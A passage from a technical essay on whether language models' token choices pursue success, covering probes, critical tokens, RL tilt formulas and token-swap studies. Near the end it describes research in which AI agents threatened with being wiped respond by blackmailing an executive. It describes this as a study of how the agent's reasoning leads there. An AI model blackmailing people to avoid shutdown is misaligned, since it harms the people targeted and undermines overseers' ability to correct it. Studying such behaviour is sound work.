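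Zur and colleagues found that the model was easier to steer at tokens where it was more uncertain. This fits the idea that an intervention works best while several outcomes are still possible. But they studied the outcomes available from a position, while the token test compares the available tokens to find which is better. A model could represent that its answer is still uncertain without having any information about which token would help.

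### What happens when a probe chooses the token?

A probe that ranks candidates well might still be useless for choosing them, for instance if it works only on text like its training data. Yang and colleagues therefore used a probe to choose tokens while Qwen3-1.7B was writing. They trained it on 400 of the problems and tested it on the other 100, generating two solutions per problem.

Each solution began with 4,000 tokens of ordinary sampling. Over the next 4,000 tokens, the researchers intervened at up to 64 high-entropy positions, forcing one of the plausible candidates each time. They then returned to ordinary sampling and measured success over 128 continuations. The experiment compared three ways of choosing the forced token against a baseline with no intervention.

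| Choice at uncertain positions | Success rate | Difference from ordinary sampling (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 50.2% | – |
| Most probable token | 50.6% | +0.4 points (−3.5 to +4.2) |
| Uniform choice | 51.8% | +1.6 points (−2.0 to +5.3) |
| Probe's top choice | 54.5% | +4.3 points (+0.6 to +8.3) |

The row for uniform choice also tests the main question. The researchers ignored the model's own probabilities and picked uniformly at random among the plausible tokens, up to 64 times in one solution, and success did not fall. If the model's probabilities at these positions had strongly favoured correct answers, uniform choice should have done clearly worse. The interval still allows for a total benefit of up to about 2 points from the model's own probabilities.

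The probe did better than ordinary sampling, and its advantage grew with the limit on interventions, from 0.6 points at a limit of 8 to 2.1 at 16 and 3.7 at 32. Only the interval for a limit of 64 excludes zero. The most relevant comparison is with uniform choice, which also forces a plausible token and whose only difference is that it doesn't use the probe. The probe did better than uniform choice by 2.7 points, with an interval from −0.8 to 6.2, so it remains uncertain whether the probe's information helps.

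The researchers chose this version of the probe after an analysis that included the 100 test problems. To check whether this mattered, they looked separately at 61 test problems that had contributed no pairs to the AUC. The gain over ordinary sampling on those problems was 4.7 points (interval 0.7 to 9.5), so reusing the test problems is unlikely to explain the whole result.

In the 1990s, Tesauro and Galperin found that a backgammon program could choose much better moves by using the results of its own play. The probe experiment suggests something similar for this language model, but with a much smaller improvement. If every solution used all 64 interventions, the gain was about 0.07 points per forced token.

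We also don't know what the probe responds to. It might detect something specific about the solution, or it might favour words that tend to lead to more careful checking in any problem. Either could raise the success rate. Either way, a researcher who found the signal in the activations and assumed it guided the model's choices would have been wrong about those positions.

### Which single tokens damage an answer?

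A few token choices could matter a lot even if averages over uncertain positions don't show it. Several studies have looked for such choices by tracking the success rate through an answer to find the tokens where it changes.

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 200 wrong answers from the base version of Llama-3-8B, 100 each on the maths problem collections GSM8K and MATH, and sampled 64 continuations after every token. They defined a critical token as the first one after which none of the 64 continuations reached the correct answer, provided that the success rate then stayed below 5% for the rest of the answer. In one example, every continuation failed after the model wrote "owed", but replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

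The researchers found a critical token in every wrong MATH answer and in 99 of the 100 from GSM8K. This is not very surprising, because a wrong answer has to reach a point where recovery is almost impossible, at the latest when it states the wrong result. In the more informative replacement experiment, the researchers blocked the critical token and made the model pick another, and about 30% of the continuations reached the correct answer.

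In 65% of the GSM8K answers and 87% of the MATH answers, the critical token was not the error that a human reader would mark. In MATH, the critical token came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times.

We can't tell from these results whether the model favoured the critical token. If the success rate is zero after the critical token and averages 30% after the alternatives, then the success rate just before it is 30% multiplied by the probability of choosing an alternative. That would be 3% if the model strongly favoured the critical token, giving it a probability of 0.9, and 27% if the model gave it a probability of only 0.1 and sampled it by bad luck.

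*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025), a later paper, uses the same term quite differently. It starts from correct answers and calls a token critical if replacing it with any of the likely alternatives leads to a wrong answer. It checks each alternative with a single greedy continuation rather than estimating a success rate.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft model, looks for tokens that raise or lower the success rate. Its pivotal token search measures this rate at the start and end of a piece of text. If the two rates differ by more than a threshold, the search splits the piece and repeats the process until it has narrowed the change down to a single token. This avoids testing every position, but it can miss a token if a later one cancels its effect. The developers applied the search only to questions with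 a success rate between 20% and 80%, since pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard ones.

In one example in the report, a GPT-4o solution with 529 continuations from each token, the model favoured the worse token at one position and the better token at a later one. At the earlier position, it gave "product" a probability of 0.66 and "negative" 0.31. It sampled "negative", and the success rate rose by at least 20 points. "Negative" must therefore have been at least 29 points better than the average alternative, which was nearly always "product". At the later position, the model sampled a token with a probability of 0.12, and the success rate fell by at least 20 points. The token it had given 0.88 was better by at least 23 points.

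Pivotal tokens are often not errors. In another example from the report, the model succeeded more often with one of two equally valid ways of clearing fractions from an equation. The developers turned such cases into training pairs, each with a better and a worse token after the same prefix. After a training stage made up mostly of these pairs, the model's score rose from 77.1% to 80.5% on MATH and from 47.3% to 53.6% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. We can't tell how much the choice of single tokens contributed, because the stage also gave the model more practice on similar questions.

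Ko and colleagues flagged 709 "cliff tokens", where the estimated success rate drops sharply, in 1,610 answers from seven models. Some of these drops are noise, but the largest are hard to explain that way. Eighty of the tokens had drops of at least 50 percentage points, or about one for every 20 answers.

New continuations sampled around the first flagged token in each wrong answer also support a real effect. On the MATH500 problems, continuations that started before the token had a success rate 9 to 32 points higher than those that started after it, depending on the model. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for five of the seven models. Of all answers with at least one cliff token, 32% still ended correctly, so the damage was often reversible.

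Between 38% and 82% of the flagged tokens were the model's most probable choice, so bad luck in sampling doesn't explain all of them. Some of these were near-certain tokens that could hardly have changed the outcome. Without these, the most probable choice still made up about two-thirds of the flagged tokens for Qwen3-8B and one-third for Llama-3.1-8B.

Less probable choices were still far more common among cliff tokens than among all tokens, at 53% versus 5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 18% versus 3% for Qwen3-8B. This could mean that the models usually gave the most probability to a better token and went wrong when sampling picked a different one.

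However, improbable tokens can change the success rate more in either direction. By the earlier formula for these drops, a token with a probability of 0.9 moves the rate by a tenth of the difference in success rate between it and the alternatives, while a token with a probability of 0.1 moves it by nine-tenths. Even if probability and value were unrelated, improbable tokens would be overrepresented among both sharp drops and sharp rises, but Ko and colleagues counted only the drops.

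They also released the estimated success rate at every token, which would allow a better test without new sampling. A researcher could average the change in success rate, counting both rises and falls, over every sampled token that was not the model's most probable choice. If the average were negative, the model's top choices would have been better on average than the tokens it sampled. This test would cover positions at every level of entropy, unlike the candidate-value dataset.

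## Does reinforcement learning tilt token choices toward the reward?

The candidate-value dataset compares tokens within one model at a time, so it can't show how training affected the model's preferences. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable, and an answer becomes more probable only if some of its tokens do. For an idealised form of training, we can calculate exactly how much each token's probability should change.

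### The predicted tilt

Some training methods charge the model a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The idealised objective is to maximise

average score − λ × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence here is the average of log( P(answer) / P_ref(answer) ) over the model's own answers, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, give the standard solution for whole answers:

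P*(answer) = P_ref(answer) × exp(R / λ) / Z

R is the answer's score, and Z rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. To get the probability of a next token, add up P* over every answer that starts with the prefix and that token, then divide by the total for every answer that starts with the prefix. Z and the probability of the prefix cancel, which leaves

p*(a) = p_ref(a) × W(prefix + a) / W(prefix)

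where W is the average of exp(R/λ) over the reference model's continuations. So the ideal model multiplies each reference probability by the average of exp(R/λ) after that token, divided by the same average at the prefix.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works token by token instead. (The paper writes the penalty λ as β, which already stands for the inverse temperature here.) It gives each prefix a soft value, similar to the one in the calculation of MEG. If the score comes only at the end of the answer, applying the paper's equations repeatedly gives a soft value of λ × log W, and therefore the same formula. The change in a token's log-probability, multiplied by λ, equals the amount that token adds to the soft value.

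With a pass-or-fail objective, W depends only on the reference model's success rate q:

W = 1 + q × (exp(1/λ) − 1)

Suppose the 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30 in the three-token example are now the reference model's success rates after A, B and C. Its success rate at the prefix is 0.54. With λ = 0.5, W is 5.47 after A, 4.19 after B, 2.92 after C and 4.45 at the prefix. The table shows the ideal model's probabilities for different penalties.

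| Penalty λ | A | B | C | Success rate from the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the reference model) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Approaching zero | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The odds of success rise by a factor of exp(1/λ). With λ = 0.5, they go from 1.17 to 8.7.

### The ceiling

As λ approaches zero, the factor for each token approaches q/V, where V is now the reference model's success rate at the prefix. For A, this is 0.70/0.54, or about 1.3. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model becomes the reference model conditioned on success. We would get the same probabilities by sampling many answers from the reference model, discarding the failures, and counting how often each token comes next.

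The tilt has a ceiling because the ideal model also becomes more likely to succeed after each token. With λ = 0.5, it succeeds 95% of the time after A, 88% after B and 76% after C. In the limit it always succeeds after any of them, so avoiding B more strongly would increase the penalty for moving away from the reference model without raising the success rate.

The measured effect of training depends on which model generates the continuations. With λ = 0.5, the ideal model's local gain over the reference model is 1.4 percentage points if the continuations come from the ideal model, and 3.2 points if they come from the reference model. In the limit, where the tilt is greatest, the first figure falls to zero and the second rises to 4.1 points. To find out whether training moved probability towards tokens that were already better, a researcher should therefore take the candidate values from the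 reference model.

With values from the reference model, the largest possible local gain is

variance of the candidate values / V

where the variance uses the reference model's token probabilities. In the example, this is 0.0224/0.54. The gaps between real candidates are much smaller. If their success rates have a standard deviation of 2.3 points and V is 50%, the ceiling is only about 0.1 points. A small gain at one position is therefore what the theory predicts, even for a model under extreme pressure to succeed. Detecting it takes about 25 times as many positions as a gain of half a point, if the noise is the same.

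A token's probability can rise by a larger factor on hard problems. If the reference model succeeds 8% of the time, a token that guaranteed success could become 12.5 times as probable.

The trained model in the example gives A a probability of 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.52. No value of λ can produce this. Making the reference model more decisive wouldn't produce it alone either, because A and B started with equal probabilities and would stay equal. There are several other possible explanations:

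- The training had no penalty. Any model that always succeeds is then optimal, however far it is from the reference model.
- The model couldn't learn to finish well from B, so avoiding B was still useful. The formula assumes that training can reach any distribution over answers. Entesari and colleagues point out that their steering method can't, and a real network has limits too.
- Training tilted the probabilities and also made them more decisive, or the researcher sampled the two models at different temperatures.

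### Fitting β to the change

The inverse temperature β summarises the tilt in one number. Fitting it means multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by exp(β × Q), rescaling the results to sum to 1, and finding the β at which the average candidate value matches the trained model's 0.60. A β of 1 gives 0.56, 2 gives 0.58 and 3 gives 0.60, so the fitted β is about 3.0. The fitted probabilities are 0.59, 0.32 and 0.09, close to the trained model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

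For a pass-or-fail objective, β can be read as 1/λ only when the penalty is large. The ideal model with λ = 0.5 has a fitted β of 1.5, although 1/λ is 2. In the limit as λ approaches zero, β is about 2.0. The example's β of 3.0 is another sign that the example is above the ceiling.

A good fit is evidence about training pressure because the reference model's probabilities already reflect grammar, common phrasing and whatever it learned about solving problems, which leaves only the change from those probabilities to explain. If training had altered only the model's style, there would be little reason for the changes to match the success rates of the reference model's continuations across hundreds of positions, so a match makes the reward the more likely cause.

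Training may also have just concentrated probability on tokens that were already likely. To allow for this, the researcher can raise each reference probability to a power α and fit α and β together. An α above 1 indicates this concentration, and β then measures the remaining relation with value. The fit needs a single α and β for many prefixes, because two parameters can fit any probabilities exactly at one prefix with three candidates (unless the tokens' values and reference log-probabilities fall on one line).

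Estimating token values from the reference model's continuations, rather than the trained model's, avoids a problem of reversed cause and effect. Training may have made the model better at finishing answers that start with the tokens it favours. Those tokens would then have high values because the model favours them, rather than being favoured because their values are high.

The researcher still has to choose the objective before running the test, because Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some reward on its tokens, though that reward may be irregular. It would be informative if the model's token choices fit the reward used in training well and fit plausible rivals, such as giving short answers, less well.

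### What one training update does

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, tested whether training updates move probability towards better tokens. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem, eight in this study, and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, whether or not it helped. The credit is positive if the answer scored above the average and negative if it scored below.

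Researchers recorded the probability of every token immediately before and after an update. Nearly half the tokens moved in the opposite direction to the one we might expect from their answer's score, becoming less probable in successful answers or more probable in failed ones. The shares of boosted and suppressed tokens were very similar in successful and failed answers. When the researchers trained on successful answers alone, most of this effect disappeared.

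Their explanation is that tokens affect one another through the parameters they share. To a first approximation,

change in log-probability of token j ∝ Σ A_k × (overlap between the gradients of j and k)

The sum runs over all tokens k in the batch, including j, and A_k is the credit that k receives. A token's gradient is the direction of parameter change that raises its probability fastest. Two gradients overlap most when they belong to the same vocabulary item in similar contexts and the model was unsure about it both times. If a phrase appears equally often in successful and failed answers, the upward and downward pushes on its probability roughly cancel. If it is more common in successful answers, the net push is upward. A token has a positive advantage when it is more common among successes than among failures, so this mechanism could in principle find better tokens from scores for whole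 answers.

The researchers checked this directly by removing selected tokens from an update and measuring the effect on other tokens. When the removed token and the other token were the same vocabulary item and both had low confidence, the removed token had raised the other's probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% for randomly chosen tokens.

They then estimated values for equal numbers of boosted and suppressed tokens. For each token, they sampled 256 continuations after it and 256 from the prefix before it. They subtracted the second success rate from the first and divided the difference by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The division turns the token's advantage over the model's average choice into its advantage over the alternatives.

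On average, boosted tokens had higher values than suppressed ones in both successful and failed answers. Testing the two groups separately matters because successful answers probably contain better tokens regardless of what an update does to them. The gap widened when the researchers applied repeated updates to the same batch, used larger batches, or used more answers per problem.

In the batch-size experiments, the researchers plotted the gap in thousandths, so it is on the order of 0.1 percentage points, which is hard to measure. With success rates near 50%, the difference between two averages of 256 continuations each has a standard error of 4.4 points, and for a token with a probability of 0.9 the division increases this to 44 points. Even without the division, detecting a gap of 0.1 points with 80% power would take about 30,000 tokens in each group and some 30 million continuations.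 Success rates near 0 or 1 would reduce the noise, but the gap's sign, which was the same in both kinds of answer, still deserves more weight than its exact size.

The researchers also ranked tokens by entropy and averaged the gap over the top 10%, 20% and so on. The average rose until they had included roughly the top 40%, then fell. It could rise only if the added tokens had larger gaps, on average, than those already included, so the gap was not largest where the model was most uncertain. There were hints of the same pattern in the candidate-token study by Yang and colleagues. Testing only the most uncertain positions could therefore miss much of what training does.

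When nearly all the answers failed or nearly all succeeded, the gap shrank and sometimes became negative. Cancellation needs both failed and successful answers in the same update. When either kind is scarce, training can raise the probability of tokens that are slightly worse than those it suppresses, even if every score is correct.

Two changes to the training support this account. One kept all the answers to a problem in the same update, and the other delayed the update until the batch had enough successes and failures. With both changes, the average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3-4B-Base. The 7B model's larger improvement is harder to interpret because its ordinary training run collapsed, and the changes may have helped mainly by preventing that.

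This training used no penalty for departing from the reference model, so the tilt formula and its ceiling don't apply directly. The expected update also depends on how often the model samples each token. In a simplified model with a separate parameter for each token at a prefix, the expected update to a token's parameter is proportional to p × (Q − V). Starting from the reference probabilities in the example, this is 0.064 for A, −0.016 for B and −0.048 for C. C is 24 points worse than average and A is only 16 points better, but C's update is smaller because the model samples C half as often. Rare tokens can therefore stay well above or below their ideal probabilities for a long time.

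### Swapping tokens between models

A single update shows the direction of training but not how much the changed token choices matter by the end of training. Researchers have tested that effect by having one model write an answer and inserting the other model's tokens at selected positions.

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant that allows larger increases in probability and has no KL penalty. The researchers compared each trained model's next-token distribution with the base model's at every position in text the trained model had written. The distributions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

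They then swapped tokens in both directions, only where the distributions differed by more than a threshold. The problems came from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for US school students. The table shows how many swaps it took to raise the base model to about the trained model's success rate, or to remove the trained model's advantage.

| Training and test | Trained model's tokens inserted into base model's answers | Base model's success rate | Base model's tokens inserted into trained model's answers | Trained model's success rate |
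|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 26% to under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 13% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 45% to under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% to under 4.5% |

A small share of positions therefore accounts for most of the gain, but for DAPO that share is still hundreds of tokens per answer. Success changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, and no single swap was decisive. On AIME 2024, each inserted token added about 0.4 points on average for SimpleRL and 0.13 for DAPO.

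The trained models mostly favoured tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Where the distributions differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%. We would expect this if training mainly reweights existing options, as in the tilt formula. But some of DAPO's large changes were at positions where the base model had low entropy, so a search for high-entropy positions would miss them.

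These swaps don't show whether the trained model chose better tokens or just chose less randomly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They compared the most probable token from Qwen3-4B-Base with the most probable token from a GRPO-trained version at every step. When the two differed, they inserted the trained model's token. Otherwise, the base model sampled as usual. They tested each method with 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems.

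| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same start, base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's top token where the models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The swaps affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%. Taking the base model's top token at the points of disagreement recovered much less, so most of the benefit came from the trained model's preferred tokens and only a little from choosing decisively. On the easier MATH-500 problems, swaps recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models. Sampling from a sharpened version of the base model recovered only 18% to 27%. Zhang and colleagues cite three other studies from 2026 in which swapping tokens recovered most of the trained model's accuracy.

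In 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about 75% of the replacement tokens made ordinary changes of wording. Words that open an answer or signal a pause, such as "Alright" and "Wait", made up about 2%. Forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered success to 4.5%, so the benefit depended on where the tokens were inserted.

The "Alright" experiment is a local rollout test at the first position of the answer. The candidate value was 13.2%, and the prefix value was 10.0%. The estimate is rough because the base model's success rate varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%.

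If those two values held for a typical problem, the tilt formula would let training multiply the probability of "Alright" by at most 1.3. The base model favoured a different first token, so its probability of "Alright" was below 0.5, and the formula would keep the trained probability below about 0.66. Yet the trained model opened with "Alright" consistently. Training seems to have raised the probability well beyond what the token's value for the base model would justify. One possible reason is that the same opening can earn credit on every problem, so the increases accumulate long after the choice has stopped mattering much.

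Another result from the same study suggests that the formula doesn't describe real training well. Under the formula, training raises the odds of success by the same factor on every problem. To raise average success from 10.3% to 19.8%, as training did in a larger run, that factor would have to be at least 1.9. On problems the base model rarely solves, this would be almost like doubling the number of attempts. Going from 128 to 256 attempts let the base model solve 9 percentage points more of the problems at least once, so the trained model should have been several points ahead at 256 attempts. Instead, the trained model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Training had probably made some problems harder for the model, which could happen if training concentrated on a few approaches instead of favouring every approach that worked.

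The model that mixed the two solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model. It used the trained model's preferred tokens at about 4% of positions but kept more of the base model's variety elsewhere. So at least some of the narrowing wasn't necessary for the higher success rate.

Swap experiments measure the combined effect of many choices, and some of the inserted tokens may have made no difference or reduced success. To see how many were improvements, a researcher could take positions where the models disagree, force each model's preferred token, and let the base model finish. The average difference in success would show whether training tends to replace a token with one that was already better for the base model. Neither swap study measured this one position at a time, except for the opening word.

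## Do local gains add up to pursuit of a goal over a whole answer?

By an identity from reinforcement learning, the local gains at each position in a model's answers add up to exactly its lead over a reference model, as long as the reference model writes the continuations. If the model continues its own text instead, as in most studies of candidate tokens, the total can be far too high or far too low. For a model that is good at repairing its mistakes, this total can be close to zero.

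### The performance difference identity

Suppose a trained model writes an answer and, at every prefix, we know how often the reference model would succeed if it took over from there. At the start, this is the reference model's ordinary success rate. Once the answer is complete, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The changes from token to token add up to the difference between those two values. Over many answers, the final values average out to the trained model's success rate, so the changes add up, on average, to the trained model's success rate minus the reference model's.

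At any one prefix, the average change over the tokens the trained model might choose is its local gain over the reference model, with candidate values from the reference model's continuations. If J is a model's success rate over whole answers, then

J(trained) − J(reference) = E_trained [ Σ_t Σ_a ( p(a) − p_ref(a) ) × Q_ref(a) ]

E_trained is the average over answers written by the trained model, t runs over the positions in an answer, and a runs over the whole vocabulary.

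Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this for decisions that go on indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less. Text generation ends, so later rewards don't need to be discounted. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use the undiscounted form to study how a learner can imitate an expert, and trace the idea to Howard (1960).

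A model's own chance of success stays the same on average as it writes. The reference model's chance of success, measured at each point in the trained model's answers, does change on average, and the total average change equals the difference between the two models' success rates.

The identity also has a mirror version, which comes from swapping the two models' roles. The reference model writes the text, and the trained model continues from each candidate:

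J(trained) − J(reference) = E_reference [ Σ_t Σ_a ( p(a) − p_ref(a) ) × Q_trained(a) ]

This is the form that Viano and colleagues use, with the expert in the trained model's place and the learner in the reference model's.

### Whose text and whose continuations

An invented example shows why the combination matters. In it, an answer consists of two choices. The first is between methods X and Y, and the second decides whether the final answer is correct.

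| Model | Chooses X | Correct after X | Correct after Y | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Trained | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% |

The answer ends after the second choice, so the local gain of that choice is the same whichever model writes the continuations. It is 40 percentage points after X and 20 after Y. The local gain of the first choice is 5 points if the reference model continues and 10 if the trained model does. The table shows the totals for each combination.

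| Who writes the prefix | Who continues | Gain at the first choice | Average gain at the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Reference | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Reference | Trained | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Trained | Trained | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Reference | Reference | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The true difference is 40 points. The trained model chooses X more often, and X is also where it has improved most. The total includes the benefit of this combination twice, once at each choice, when the trained model writes both the prefix and the continuation, but omits it when the reference model writes both.

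Kakade and Langford call the average gain for that last combination the policy advantage. It predicts the effect of moving the reference model slightly towards the trained model, but not the effect of a large change, because the trained model then reaches prefixes that the reference model seldom visits. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives a bound on the error that grows with the square of the largest change in the policy. For trained language models, this bound is too loose to be useful. If we treat 2,000 tokens as the effective horizon and assume that no token changes the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, the allowance for error exceeds 40 points once the two models' next-token distributions differ by more than about 0.05 percentage points at any prefix.

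Schulman and colleagues also point out that if the local gain is zero or positive at every prefix, with values taken from the reference model's continuations, the trained model must do at least as well overall as the reference model. The reverse doesn't hold, since a trained model can make a few bad choices and still do much better overall.

### How small is a typical gain?

Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 30% to 70% on answers of 2,000 tokens. The average local gain is then 0.02 percentage points per token. Detecting a gain that small at a single position would take about 16 million continuations, under the same assumptions that gave 25,000 for a gain of 0.5 points.

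The gain is probably less evenly spread than that. It would average 0.4 points per position if it all came from 100 positions, and 4 points if it all came from ten. The token swaps suggest that a few per cent of the positions in an answer matter, but even then most of their effects would be too small to detect individually.

Averaging over random positions doesn't estimate the total well either, because scaling the average up to a whole answer also scales up its error. A standard error of 0.15 points per position becomes 60 points over an answer with 400 real choices. If only the total matters, it is better to have both models answer the questions and compare their scores.

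The identity is more useful for locating where the difference arises. A researcher could take 1,000 of the trained model's answers, cut each one every 200 tokens, and have the reference model finish it once from each cut. The average success rate at each cut would have a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The rise from one cut to the next estimates the sum of the local gains in between, so about 10,000 continuations would show which parts of the answer contribute most. This handover test also doesn't require a list of candidate tokens, so it doesn't exclude any that fall below a probability threshold. The cuts have to be at fixed token counts rather than fixed fractions of the answer, because an answer's final length depends on what comes after the cut.

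### When recovery hides the goal

In the three-token example, the reference model succeeds 70%, 50% and 30% of the time after A, B and C. The trained model writes the same working as the reference model after each token, but before it answers, it checks its result and corrects 96% of wrong results. It therefore succeeds 98.8%, 98.0% and 97.2% of the time.

From this prefix, the trained model succeeds 98.4% of the time and the reference model 54%. But the trained model's local gain over the reference model is only 0.24 points when the trained model writes the continuations, compared with 6 points when the reference model writes them. If the trained model corrected every wrong result, the candidate values would all be 100% and the gain would be zero. The more reliably a model reaches a goal from any point, the less each token choice affects its success, so a test that uses the model's own continuations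 can fail to detect goal pursuit when it is most effective.

If the model has only one chance to repair an error, the missing gain turns up later, at the token that starts the repair. If it has several chances, the gain may not turn up there. Suppose the working contains an error and there are ten points left where the model could write "Wait" and fix it. At each one, the trained model does so half the time and the reference model never does, so the trained model succeeds 99.9% of the time and the reference model always fails.

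Stopping the trained model from writing "Wait" at the first of these points does very little harm, because it can still write it at nine later points. The table gives each point's average contribution in percentage points, taking into account how often the writer reaches that point with the error still uncorrected.

| Chance to repair | Trained model's text, reference continues | Reference model's text, trained continues | Trained model's text, trained continues |
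|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Tenth | 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 |
| All ten | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1.0 |

With the trained model's own text and continuations, the gains total 1 point, although the real difference is 99.9. Both versions of the identity give the correct total, but one assigns most of it to the first chance and the other to the last. A researcher can therefore measure how much the choices contribute together but can't tell which token was responsible.

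This affects how we should read the candidate-token study by Yang and colleagues, who let each model continue its own text. The near-zero gains at uncertain positions could mean that the models did not prefer the better tokens, or that they repaired most of the damage from worse ones. The same applies to the finding that up to 64 random choices in one solution did not measurably reduce success. Giving the same prefixes and forced tokens to a base model would help separate these explanations, provided the base model could solve the problems often enough for its success rates to differ.

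### Disturbing the text

A researcher can also set out to measure recovery. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, two forum users, habryka and dxu, discuss a definition that suits this approach. On this view, a system represents a goal when a description of the outcome is simpler than an equivalent set of rules for the paths that lead to it. If something pushes such a system off one path, we would expect it to find another.

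To test this, the researcher damages the text, for example by forcing a poor token or inserting a false step, and measures how often the model still reaches the outcome. The reference model continues from the same damaged text. The two losses can then be combined into one number:

recovery share = 1 − (trained model's loss of success) / (reference model's loss of success)

In the three-token example, forcing C instead of A lowers the reference model's success rate by 40 points and the trained model's by 1.6, so the recovery share is 96%. The reference model's loss is needed to show that the disturbance did harm, because a harmless one would also leave the trained model's success rate unchanged.

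In informal observations, some chatbots tuned on human feedback started an unrhymed poem when asked for one, then slipped back into rhyme after a few lines. Older base models tended to write the unrhymed poem and then move on to something else, such as a blog post. Nobody counted how often this happened, and the tuned models might have favoured rhyming words at every line. A proper test would force several unrhymed lines, then measure how often and how quickly each model returned to rhyme.

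In the dialogue, habryka and dxu also consider why models trained only to imitate text might rarely recover from mistakes. People learn to avoid whatever throws them off track, but an imitating model gets no feedback on its own weaknesses and may repeat the same mistake every time. The argument is less convincing for reasoning models trained on the correctness of their final answers, since that training can reward recovering from a mistake. The Qwen3-4B answer that recovered after "But wait" shows that this happens, but not how reliably.

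### Sentences that change the course of an answer

Repairs usually take more than one token, so some of the best evidence comes from studying whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They sampled 100 continuations from the start of each sentence in a solution, stopping once they reached a sentence from which almost all continuations gave the same answer.

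They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the model's final answers after that sentence with its final answers when it wrote something different in its place. They counted a replacement as different if a language model's numerical representations of the two sentences' meanings were less similar than those of the median pair of sentences in their data. They compared the two sets of answers using KL divergence, which measures the size of the change but not whether the sentence helped.

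Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back over earlier work, were more important on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, calculations had the most effect. This is probably because a calculation supplies something the answer needs, but once the model has settled on a plan, it will usually redo a calculation that is removed, which it can't do if it is interrupted.

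In one solution, the model recovered from a mistake. The problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary, without a leading zero. The estimated chance of success fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, when the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. The model later found that its two answers disagreed, checked both calculations and explained the mistake.

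The model recovers here, but the earlier fall in its success rate is evidence that it often doesn't. If it reliably found the error, its chance of success would have stayed high while it was pursuing the wrong answer. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally examine error correction, or cases where several routes lead to the same result.

### Removing an idea from an agent's reasoning

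*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, addresses this question using a scenario in which an AI agent learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the agent within minutes. The researchers took 20 responses that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

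Deleting a sentence may have no effect because the model writes the same idea again a few lines later. The researchers therefore measured resilience, which is the number of times they had to intervene before the idea stayed away:

1. Resample the text from the sentence onwards.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, resample from the new sentence and add one to the count.
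4. Stop when nothing similar appears.

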